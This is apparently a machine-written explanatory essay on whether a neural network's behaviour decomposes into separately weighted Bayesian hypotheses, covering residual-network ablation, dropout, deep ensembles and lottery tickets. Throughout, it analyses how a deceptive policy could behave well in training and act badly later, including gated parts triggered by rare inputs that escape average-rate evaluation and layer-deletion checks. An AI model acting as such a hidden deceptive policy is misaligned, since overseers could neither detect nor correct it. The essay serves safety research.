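# Whether a neural network's behavior decomposes into separately weighted hypotheses

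## The mixture picture and the tests a network would have to pass

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable values. A training procedure sets these values through repeated small corrections on examples. The network's builders can inspect every value, but they usually cannot tell which parts do what. In Bayesian statistics, a learner keeps several hypotheses at once, gives each a share of its confidence, and uses those shares as weights when it averages their predictions. The mixture picture is the claim that a neural network works this way, so that its output is a weighted average of the predictions of several complete hypotheses.

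The claim matters in AI safety because one of the hypotheses might be a deceptive policy, which behaves well in training in order to pursue another goal later. If a network were a mixture and a deceptive policy carried, say, a thousandth of the total weight, the policy would have roughly a thousandth of the influence. Engineers could perhaps find it and remove it, and its share would grow only as evidence supported it. None of these reassurances follows if networks work in some other way.

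### How a Bayesian mixture predicts and learns

Take a learner with hypotheses h₁, h₂ and so on, each of which gives a probability to every possible next observation x. The learner also holds a weight for each hypothesis, and the weights add up to one. Its own prediction is

p(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …

When an observation x arrives, Bayes' rule replaces each weight wᵢ with wᵢhᵢ(x) / p(x). Suppose two weather hypotheses start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The mixture predicts rain with probability 0.6. If it rains, the first hypothesis's weight rises from 1/2 to (1/2 × 0.8) / 0.6, or 2/3. This updated weight, called the posterior weight, reflects how well the hypothesis has predicted so far and multiplies its next prediction.

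The update depends only on the probabilities that the hypotheses assigned to observed events. If two hypotheses have made the same predictions about everything so far, the ratio of their weights stays exactly where it started, however much data comes in. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a proof. Its hypotheses are programs, and a program's prior weight halves with each bit of its length. For every program in the mixture, the paper constructs a twin that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and from then on predicts the actions of a policy that gets close to the maximum reward. The twin needs some extra code to describe the event and the goal. If that code is Δ bits long, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight and keeps that share until the event occurs. For example, if Δ were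 ten, 2^−Δ would be about a thousandth.

This is the worry about deceptive policies in its simplest mathematical form. Good behavior in training is not evidence against a hypothesis that also predicts it. The twin is the original program plus a condition, and an explicit mixture would store both in full, but a real network with limited capacity might store the shared part only once.

### A learner that keeps its hypotheses in a list

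In at least one design, the hypotheses and their weights exist as separate, readable objects. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that watches a demonstrator and tries to act as the demonstrator would. The learner starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate policies, each of which gives a probability to every action after any history of events. The list could be every program that runs in linear time, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. The learner multiplies each candidate's prior weight by the probabilities that the candidate gave to the demonstrator's actual choices, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

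The learner then ranks the candidates by posterior weight and forms a top set. A candidate belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it, where α is a small number that the programmers choose. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any member of the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator to pick the action. The probability of a query is therefore zero when the top candidates all agree and close to one when they disagree sharply.

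The paper illustrates the procedure with a travel agency whose demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation is a string of four yes-or-no features, and a candidate policy fixes the probability of each feature for each client at 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² candidates, or about half a million. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the learner 20 times for 32,768 steps each. It queried the demonstrator about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit over bad recommendations. Partway through one run, the highest-weighted candidate gave a certain recommendation for the second client a probability of 0.222. Other candidates in the top set gave it probabilities from 0.111 to 0.444, and the learner used the lowest, 0.111.

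This learner keeps a Bayesian posterior but does not act on the weighted average, which appears in the paper's mathematics as the "Bayes-mixture". Its acting rule is more cautious, because a candidate with a tiny posterior weight can hold an action's probability down as long as it clears the threshold for the top set.

This caution makes several guarantees possible. The probability of a query shrinks toward zero over time, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes over the learner's whole life is finite. The chance that the demonstrator's true policy ever drops out of the top set is at most α divided by that policy's prior weight. With half a million equally weighted candidates and α at 10⁻¹⁴, that bound is about five in a billion. Under some conditions, an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge also stays unlikely with the learner in charge. These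 guarantees assume that the true policy is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many realistic settings. The guarantees also depend on a good choice of α, for which the paper offers no general method.

Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a way to limit what a deceptive hypothesis could do. When such a hypothesis turns treacherous, it has to predict something different from the honest ones, and the difference triggers a query. This works only if the software can list its hypotheses, run each one, and read their weights.

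### From a list of hypotheses to a network

Neural networks do not come with such a list. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) contrasts the models of classical statistics, which are small and have the structure that people give them, with modern networks, which start large and unorganized and acquire structure as they train.

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own adjustable values, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. These weights are unrelated to the posterior weights of a Bayesian learner. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output. To get probabilities, the program exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results, so adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds of that output by about 2.7.

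Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which runs the network on some examples, measures the error, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps many thousands or millions of times. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes machine learning in general as "searching over computer programs". This leaves open whether the search ends with one program that training has gradually reshaped or a bundle of programs among which training has shifted the emphasis.

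Alignment researcher Abram Demski called the second possibility the "ensemble learning hypothesis" in the discussion of his post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. Under this hypothesis, big networks work basically as big ensembles of hypotheses, and learning sorts through the ensemble to find a good one. In the simplest version, each hypothesis has one neuron in the next-to-last layer, and training mostly adjusts the multiplier that the last layer applies to each neuron. Demski used the idea to argue that some networks might already contain deceptive subnetworks before training, though he called his argument a bit sloppy. He assumed the hypothesis for the sake of that argument and gave no measurements to support it.

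The main doubt about the mixture picture came up in the thread under Cohen's post. One commenter had proposed a variant of the imitation learner whose number of queries grows roughly with ε/δ, where ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of malign hypotheses and δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the true one. Another commenter replied that this ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He added that finding a neural network seems more like searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Having to run many hypotheses would multiply the computation needed for every prediction.

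Known error bounds are lower for averaging many hypotheses than for following one. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the total error of a full Bayesian mixture grows roughly with log(1/w), while the error of a learner that always follows its current favorite can grow with 1/w. The gap arises because, as Cohen explained in the same thread, the favorites can fail one at a time. With N equally weighted hypotheses that each err at a different moment, a learner that follows the favorite may make about N mistakes before it reaches the truth. Each failure barely affects the mixture, because at every step nearly all of its weight is on hypotheses that are about to be right. So if training picks one best hypothesis, the reassuring Bayesian results about low-weight alternatives do not apply to the resulting network.

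The first commenter disagreed that an efficient algorithm has to run a single hypothesis. She granted that it would not run all of them, but thought it could probably consider several plausible ones. Her evidence was that the malign hypothesis is supposed to be an efficient algorithm, and it has to keep track of at least two possibilities, its own situation and the world it is trying to fool. She admitted that she could only speculate about neural networks. The reply was that nobody knows how to write down an efficient algorithm that considers several plausible hypotheses, and that a malign hypothesis has an easier job because it only has to think about a short list of possibilities.

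The reply is not enough to establish the mixture picture. A chess program evaluates many moves without being made of many chess programs. Similarly, a network could represent two possibilities, compare them and act on the comparison in a single computation, without component hypotheses.

A second confusion in the thread was between the training process and the network it produces. A third commenter at first objected that Cohen's paper assumed a trained network to be a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection once he saw that the Bayesian updating stood for the training process, which selects among whole models, though he still thought most of the danger lay in the ways gradient descent departs from Bayes. The mixture picture is about the inside of a single trained network. Even if training resembles Bayesian selection among millions of possible networks, the network it produces might contain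 no mixture.

Outputs alone also cannot show whether a network contains component hypotheses. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real language model, Mixtral 8x7B, hedges as a Bayesian predictor should under their theory. They found that it tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and that a second system they trained against it exploited this. That is some evidence of Bayesian-looking behavior, but a probability of 0.3 can be the equal-weight average of 0.2 and 0.4, or of 0 and 0.6, or the output of a single computation with no component hypotheses. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine the network's internals.

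### Three ways to combine an honest part and a deceptive part

Even if the parts exist, the network's behavior depends heavily on how it combines them. For example, suppose a network has an honest part and a deceptive part, and could take some bad action. The honest part gives the bad action a probability of 0.001. The deceptive part, which has a weight of 0.001, gives it a probability of 0.99.

A Bayesian mixture takes a weighted average of the probabilities, 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.99, which is about 0.002. The deceptive part doubles the risk, and it could not add much more, because under this rule a part with weight w can add at most w to any probability.

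Networks, however, often add up contributions to the logits before converting to probabilities. The closest equivalent of a mixture is then a weighted average of log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The honest part's log-odds are about −6.91 and the deceptive part's are about 4.60. The weighted average is −6.895, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00101, so the deceptive part makes almost no difference. But log-odds have no upper limit, and a part with log-odds of about 6,900 could raise the combined probability to one half with the same weight of 0.001. A small multiplier on a logit therefore limits a part's influence only if the size of that logit is also limited.

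The remaining possibility is gating, in which the input determines which part of the network acts. When the gate opens for the deceptive part, the probability of the bad action is 0.99. If this happens on one input in a thousand, the average over all inputs is about 0.002, the same as when the probabilities were averaged. An evaluator who measured only the overall rate of bad actions could not tell the gated network from the mixture. The mixture carries a slight risk on every input, whereas the gated network is as safe as the honest part on all but a few inputs, where it is nearly certain to take the bad action.

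A hypothesis's weight in a Bayesian mixture can also change while the system is running. Suppose the deceptive hypothesis starts with a weight of one thousandth, and the input contains evidence that is 1,000 times more likely under it than under the honest hypothesis. The odds on the deceptive hypothesis rise from 1:999 to 1000:999, which brings its weight to about one half.

| How the parts combine | Bad action, deceptive weight 0.001 | Bad action, after the evidence |
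|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | about 0.002 | about 0.50 |
| Average of log-odds | about 0.00101 | about 0.24 |
| Gating | 0.99 if the gate is open, 0.001 if not | the same |

A low posterior weight therefore reflects only the evidence so far, and a second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the deceptive hypothesis's weight to about 0.999. From the outside, that looks a lot like a gate opening. But a Bayesian weight rises only to the extent that the hypotheses gave the observed input different probabilities, whereas a gate can respond to anything that training happened to connect it to, such as a date or a single word.

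The imitation learner of Cohen and colleagues uses a different rule. If both parts were in its top set and only two actions were possible, it would take each action with the lower of the two probabilities the parts assign to it. It would therefore take the bad action with probability 0.001 and the other action with probability 0.01, the lower of 0.999 and 0.01, and would query the demonstrator the remaining 98.9% of the time. A network that only sums its parts has no comparable step at which disagreement between them stops the action.

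### Four tests

If the mixture picture is true of a network, the answers to four questions about its parts should all be yes. A network may well pass some of these tests and fail others.

1. Is each part a complete hypothesis? On its own, it should give a prediction or an action for every input. Taken literally this is too easy to pass, because almost any fragment of a network will produce some numbers when the rest is gone. The output has to be a competent answer across the range of inputs that the whole network handles. A neuron that responds to French text may be very useful, but it is not a hypothesis about what comes next.

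2. Can it be removed alone? The usual method is ablation: researchers switch a part off, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and measure what changes. In an exact mixture, deleting a component of weight 0.001 and rescaling the others shifts no probability by more than 0.001. A part that comes out this cleanly is separable. If other behaviors break as well, the part is entangled with them, meaning that they depend on some of the same weights or computations. Ablation can mislead, since later layers may receive inputs unlike any they met in training, and a large drop in performance could reflect that shock.

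3. Does one number multiply its prediction? In p(x) = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + …, the same wᵢ applies to every possible output x at a given moment. A part that strongly affects some outputs and leaves others alone, or whose effect depends on what other parts are doing, has no single number of this kind.

4. Does that number move with evidence as Bayes' rule requires? When an observation is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the ratio of their weights should double. This is the hardest of the four to check, because an experimenter needs to know both the number and the probabilities that each part assigned to the observation. It also has two versions, one for changes during training and one for changes as the network reads a single input, and it is far from obvious which quantity inside a network to measure for either.

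The first two questions mostly concern whether engineers could find and remove a deceptive policy, and the other two concern whether a low weight would keep it harmless until they did. For example, two independent policies behind a gate could each be complete and easy to remove, but the right input would still give the deceptive one full control, however rarely that input had appeared in training.

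## Residual networks: many short paths or one long computation

Large language models and many image classifiers are residual networks. Instead of replacing the list of numbers at each layer, a residual network keeps the old list and adds to it. Its basic unit is a block, a small group of layers that performs a calculation f, and block i turns its input yᵢ₋₁ into

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

The route that carries yᵢ₋₁ past the calculation is called a skip connection. Engineers introduced it because very deep networks were hard to train, and it has since let them train networks with more than a thousand layers. It also makes the final output a sum with one term for each block, which at first glance looks a lot like a mixture.

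### The unraveled view

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed that a residual network is really a large collection of short networks. An ensemble, in machine learning, is a group of models whose outputs someone averages. Their argument starts by substituting each block's formula into the next. With three blocks, this gives

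y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

At each block of a residual network, the data can go through the calculation or skip it, so three blocks give eight paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Veit and colleagues called this the unraveled view. The number of blocks on a path follows a binomial distribution. With three blocks, one path skips them all, three go through one block, three go through two, and one goes through all three. A network with 54 blocks has about 18 quadrillion paths, and more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks.

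### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They then deleted one block at a time, leaving only its skip connection, without retraining the network. The error rate hardly changed for most blocks. It rose modestly when they deleted one of the few blocks that reduce the size of the image. When they deleted any one layer from VGG, a 15-layer network without skip connections, its accuracy fell to chance.

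Deleting one block from a residual network removes the half of its paths that go through that block. VGG has only one path, so any deletion breaks it. In the residual network, longer paths are also more likely to be removed. If one of the 54 blocks is deleted at random, a path through 10 blocks has an 81% chance of surviving, and a path through 27 has a 50% chance.

The short paths seem to matter most in training. Veit and colleagues sent the gradient, which gradient descent uses to compute its corrections, backward along single paths of a chosen length. It shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. They multiplied the gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active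 for each batch of examples, which kept most paths in about that range. Its error rate was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Deleting several blocks at once raised the error smoothly, as losing members of an ensemble would. Deleting 10 blocks left about one path in a thousand (the paper gives a factor of a million, but 2⁴⁴/2⁵⁴ is 1/1,024). The error was then around 20%, about three times that of the intact network but mild compared with the collapse of VGG. Deleting 20 blocks severely reduced performance. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though this creates paths that never occurred in training.

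If short paths account for most of a residual network's performance, a shallow network with many parallel calculations in each block should do as well as a deep one. In *Multi-Residual Networks*, Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) built such networks with 1.7 million weights each, the same number as a 110-layer residual network. A 14-layer version with ten calculations per block had an error rate of 6.42%, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two 110-layer designs. An 8-layer version with 23 calculations per block did worse, at 7.37%. So this task doesn't require a very deep network, although some depth seems to help.

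### Why the paths are not separate predictors

Veit and colleagues conceded that residual networks are "not strict ensembles", and a small example shows why. Suppose a network has two residual blocks. The first, f₁, returns its input unchanged, and the second, f₂, returns the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5, or zero if it does not. If the network's input is 1, f₂ returns 0 when applied to either that input or the output of f₁ alone, so the four separate paths sum to 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. But in the network, f₂ receives the sum of the input and f₁'s output, which is 2. It therefore returns 0.5, and the network outputs 2.5. No single path produces the extra 0.5, which arises because f₂ is nonlinear and receives both contributions together.

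The paths also share parameters. Each block lies on half of them, so retraining or deleting one path changes others. The formula doesn't give each path its own weight either, since every block's output is added with a multiplier of one, regardless of the evidence. Even if the paths were independent, the network would be adding logits rather than averaging probabilities.

A more recent mathematical treatment makes the interaction between blocks explicit. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiplied each block's output by a small number λ and expanded the whole stack of n blocks in powers of λ:

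R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ F′ⱼ(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

Here z is the input to the stack, the first sum runs over all blocks, and the second runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. The first sum looks like an ensemble because each block acts on the original input, independently of the others. The second sum contains F′ⱼ, the derivative of the later block, which describes how that block's output changes when the earlier block slightly shifts its input. These terms correct for interactions between blocks and would make little sense as predictions on their own.

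Dherin and Munn present the theorem as a verification of the ensemble view, though they note that the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters. They are concerned that the number of terms, which grows as 2ⁿ, can make a deep network's output explode. Setting λ to 1/n turns the first sum into a plain average of the blocks and keeps training stable, but it also shrinks the interaction terms, which brings the network closer to that average. On CIFAR-10, a 1,000-layer network scaled by 1/n reached 81.5% accuracy, while one scaled by the larger 1/√n reached 86.8%. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much.

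### One estimate, refined in steps

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, raised a different objection to the ensemble view. If the network consists of many subnetworks that use different layers, each layer has to work with inputs that change from one subnetwork to the next. They argued that these inputs do not change very much. The first block in a group produces a rough estimate of some set of features, such as simple shapes, and the later blocks in the group improve that estimate without changing what it represents. If someone deletes a block, the next one receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still improve it. Swapping two blocks is mostly harmless for the same reason. Deleting a block that changes the image size does more damage because that block starts a new kind of representation.

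This account predicts that the early estimates will be right on average. Greff and colleagues tested this on a 50-layer network with 5,000 images. In the first three of its four groups of blocks, the average difference between the intermediate and final feature values was close to zero, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block. In the fourth group, the early values were too low. A running total of unrelated contributions that each average zero would also get steadily closer to its final value, which weakens this evidence.

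In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues defined refinement more precisely. When a block makes a small change to the features, the network's error changes by approximately the dot product of the block's output and the gradient of the error with respect to those features. Training should therefore push each block to move the features in a direction that reduces the error. They measured the angle between block outputs and gradients in four kinds of residual network and found that every block's output pointed at least partly against the gradient, as expected, most clearly in the later blocks. The early blocks of some networks changed the features drastically, and in two of the four designs removing the first few blocks was catastrophic.

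They also ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, with its output scaled down. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, which suggests that the block had learned a correction that helps when repeated. But there were only about 51 such images, so only about five more were classified correctly, and the average error measure on the test set got slightly worse. When the researchers made the later blocks share one set of weights throughout training, the network performed badly unless each step kept its own normalization settings, so the blocks are evidently not interchangeable copies of one step.

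Deletion experiments cannot distinguish an ensemble from step-by-step refinement, because a network would be expected to survive the loss of a block in either case. A better experiment is to remove an early block and check whether the later blocks change what they add. Members of an ensemble would add the same thing as before, while blocks that correct the current estimate would respond to the new one. Comparing the changes made by successive blocks would also help. If refinement is smooth, neighboring blocks should push the features in similar directions, whereas independent estimates with separate errors should be only weakly correlated.

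### Removing layers from language models

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes, and swaps did less harm than deletions.

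Researchers have interpreted the same kind of result in opposite ways. Lad and colleagues suggest that, from about halfway through the network, many subnetworks "vote" on the next token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that only the first layer is crucial, but connects this robustness to Greff and colleagues' proposal that neighboring layers encode similar representations.

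In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the processing of later tokens, although second-half layers were about as important as first-half layers for the current prediction.

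The first half of this model looks like one long computation, while the second half looks more like a set of independent contributions. Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as refining the next-token probabilities, but adding up independent contributions would also produce a total that gradually approaches its final value. They found no sign that the model used more layers for harder problems, although small models they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

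In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the middle layers of Pythia-410m, a small open model, changed the residual stream by similar small amounts for 99.6% of tokens. The directions of changes made by neighboring layers were only weakly correlated, which counts against smooth refinement. They also fitted a formula to the errors of about 200 models and estimated that the part of the error due to limited depth falls roughly in proportion to 1/depth, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. Averaging independent estimates would produce this scaling, but their experiments with small artificial networks showed that smooth refinement in an undertrained network also produces it. The exponent is therefore weaker evidence than the correlations for deciding between the two explanations.

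Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers form an ensemble in which each layer contributes the same answer on average, plus its own error, and adding many layers cancels some of the errors. The competing hypotheses in a Bayesian mixture, by contrast, may make completely different predictions. Deleting a layer from an ensemble of near-copies removes one noisy version of the common answer, and there is no reason to expect a few of the layers to encode a different policy.

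Other deletions do much more damage. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by filling in gaps over several passes, which layers are removed can matter more than how many. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) compared ways of skipping eight of its layers. With a method that avoids skipping consecutive layers, the model kept 94% of its original score on school mathematics and 60% on programming. When the method could skip consecutive layers, these figures fell to 40% and 8%. If the layers were interchangeable members of an ensemble, it should not matter whether the skipped ones were adjacent.

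In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) found similar structure in Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model. Skipping or repeating a run of layers that crossed the boundary at layer 6 ruined its accuracy, but running layers 18–22 twice slightly improved it. They also searched six models for combinations of skips and repeats that turned a wrong answer into a right one. They found many, but undoing one change in a successful combination usually brought the wrong answer back. The effect of skipping a layer therefore often depended on which other layers were skipped or repeated.

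### How residual networks do on the four tests

Residual networks pass the test of removal in part and fail, or give no evidence of passing, the other three.

These experiments do not show that a single path is a complete hypothesis. Veit and colleagues sent gradients along individual paths but did not measure how well one path classifies images. The path that skips every block passes the barely processed input to the last layer. Any two networks that have each lost a few blocks share nearly all their blocks, so they are hardly separate hypotheses, even though each remains a competent predictor.

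Many middle blocks can be removed one at a time with little loss, which partly supports the idea that the network decomposes into separate hypotheses. But each removed block is a contribution to a shared sum rather than a policy. Most of these experiments also measured average performance, so a layer that mattered on one input in 10,000 could be removed without visibly changing the average, and a rare behavior could survive the deletion unnoticed. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over their prompts instead of the mean, because some layers might be needed only rarely, but they used ten problems, which is too few to detect very rare effects.

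Residual networks have no single weight on each block's prediction that Bayes' rule could update. The fixed multiplier of one is the same for every block, and a block's actual influence varies with the input and with the blocks before it. The closest candidate is in highway networks, relatives of residual networks with learned gates that set how much of each feature to replace. Greff and colleagues showed that if the old and new estimates of a feature have independent errors, the best gate gives more weight to the more reliable one. If the old estimate has three times the variance of the new one, the new one should get a weight of 3/4. They derived what an ideal gate would do, and the weight applies to two estimates of one feature rather than to two policies.

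## Dropout, deep ensembles and lottery tickets

Dropout, a common training method, deliberately creates many smaller networks. Researchers have also trained several full networks side by side, put a few predictors into one network, and found small trainable networks inside large ones. All of these are closer to a mixture of separately weighted hypotheses than the paths of a residual network are.

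### What dropout averages

With dropout, the training program switches off a random set of neurons, often about half, for each batch of examples and applies gradient descent to the rest. A mask is the list of neurons that stay on. If n neurons can be switched off, there are 2ⁿ masks, each defining a subnetwork, and all the subnetworks use the same stored weights. When each neuron has an even chance of staying on, two random subnetworks typically share about half their neurons, so updating one changes nearly all the others.

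Nobody can run 2ⁿ subnetworks and average their answers. The usual shortcut is to leave every neuron on and multiply its output by the probability that training kept it. Baldi and Sadowski worked out what kind of average this gives in *Understanding Dropout* (2013). Take a network with one yes-or-no output, whose probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−S), where S is the logit. The odds of "yes" are then eˢ. If mask i has probability Pᵢ and produces logit Sᵢ, the weighted geometric mean of the odds is

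(e^S₁)^P₁ × (e^S₂)^P₂ × … = e^(P₁S₁ + P₂S₂ + …)

These odds correspond to the average logit. In a single layer, the logit is a sum with one term per input, so multiplying each term by its probability of being kept gives exactly this average. The shortcut therefore computes a normalized geometric mean of the subnetworks' probabilities. The same algebra works for a single softmax layer, which chooses among more than two outputs.

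For example, suppose two inputs add 2 and 4 to the logit (the log-odds), and each has an even chance of being kept. The four masks give logits of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. A Bayesian mixture with equal weights would average the probabilities, which gives 0.84. Dropout's scaled network averages the logits instead, which gives a logit of 3 and a probability of 0.95.

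In deeper networks, the nonlinear functions between layers make the shortcut inexact. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) tested it on some small networks by running every subnetwork and computing the exact geometric mean. The shortcut was surprisingly accurate. For deep networks in general, *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* (2016) still described the approximation's quality as "largely unknown". *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) contains a theorem that the trained network approximates a plain average of the subnetworks sampled during training. The approximation is best when the network is linear or shallow and training is slow enough to sample many masks.

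So a dropout network is something like an average of many predictors, but the weights in this average don't depend on evidence. If q is the probability of keeping a neuron, a subnetwork with k of the n neurons has weight qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With q at one half, every subnetwork has weight 2⁻ⁿ both before and after training, however badly it predicts. Training changes all the subnetworks together, whereas Bayesian updating changes the weights of fixed hypotheses.

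Dropout may also make behaviors harder to remove. If a behavior needs ten particular neurons and each is dropped half the time, all ten are on in only about one mask in a thousand, so the behavior rarely helps during training. Gradient descent should then favor behaviors that many overlapping groups of neurons can produce, and deleting a few neurons would not remove those.

### The Bayesian reading of dropout

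Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. To estimate a network's uncertainty, they left dropout on after training, ran the network many times on the same input with different units dropped, and measured how much its answers varied.

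Ian Osband objected in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) that, at a fixed dropout rate, this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, a model with a single weight θ outputs θ when its only connection is on and 0 when it is off, each half the time. If every observation equals 1, the average squared error is ½(1 − θ)² + ½, which is lowest at θ = 1. At that weight, half of the sampled predictions are 1 and half are 0, however many observations there are, whereas a Bayesian learner estimating the same constant would become more certain with every observation.

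Later methods learn the dropout rate from the data, which partly answers the objection. In the example, the best rate is zero, so the spread disappears. But a learned rate applies to a weight, a neuron or a layer, so it would not give separate posterior weights to a complete honest policy and a complete deceptive one.

### Separate networks, and several predictors in one

Training several networks is an easy way to get truly separate hypotheses. In a deep ensemble, engineers train networks of the same design from different random starting weights and average their output probabilities. The result is an explicit mixture of hypotheses, although engineers usually weight every network equally instead of updating the mixture weights by Bayes' rule.

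In *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019), Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan compared how often pairs of image classifiers disagreed. Networks trained from different starting weights differed in their predictions, even when they were about equally accurate. Variants sampled around a single trained network, including those made with dropout, gave much more similar predictions, although their weights often differed considerably.

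This suggests that the 2ⁿ subnetworks of a dropout network are mostly noisy versions of one function. A single training run seems to explore one family of similar solutions, while a deep ensemble covers several. But the comparison, like the layer deletions, could miss a difference that appears only on rare inputs.

Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) tried to fit a deep ensemble inside one network in *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*. Their design, MIMO ("multi-input multi-output"), takes M images at once and produces M answers. During training, the M images are unrelated and each answer must identify its own image. The other images only interfere with that task, so training favors keeping the M computations separate. After training, the researchers put the same image in all M slots and average the answers. Only the first and last layers need to grow, so running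 the ensemble takes little more compute than running one ordinary network.

The predictors were largely independent. Most of the internal activity the researchers examined depended mainly on one input slot, and the predictors disagreed with one another much as separately trained networks do. But a single network could hold only a few of them. A wide 28-layer residual network trained on small photographs worked best with about three, and a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection worked best with two. With more predictors, each had less of the network's capacity and became less accurate.

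MIMO shows that one network can hold several complete predictors, but it is much weaker evidence that networks do this by default, because the researchers had to remove any benefit from sharing computations. When they gave a network several outputs but only one input, the outputs were nearly the same. An honest policy and a deceptive one would receive the same input and need much of the same knowledge about the world, so ordinary training would encourage them to share computations. A much larger network might have room for more than three predictors, but the extra capacity would not itself favor keeping them separate.

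### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, a procedure known as pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the small network that survives could have learned the task on its own. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
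2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fraction of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train only these.

Repeating the cycle and deleting about a fifth of the weights each time gave better results than one large cut. Frankle and Carbin called a subnetwork a winning ticket if it matched the original network's accuracy in the same number of training steps or fewer.

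Frankle and Carbin first tested a network of 266,000 weights on handwritten digits. A ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation error 38% sooner than the full network, and one with 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights, performed as well as the full network. In three small image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks. The starting values mattered as well as the choice of connections. When they gave the 21% ticket new random starting weights, it took about 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest validation error and lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

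Frankle and Carbin concluded that a large, randomly initialized network contains a small one, the "winning ticket", that can learn the task well. The ticket is a good starting point for training but does not have to predict well beforehand. They considered whether its weights might already be close to their final values and found instead that these weights moved further during training than the others did.

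"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" also offers a stronger conjecture, which it explicitly leaves untested, that gradient descent finds a well-initialized subnetwork and trains it. This is closer to the mixture picture because it treats training as selecting among parts that already exist. The pruning experiments do not establish the conjecture, because a subnetwork that learns well alone may end up with quite different weights from the ones it acquires in the full network.

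### Larger networks need a head start

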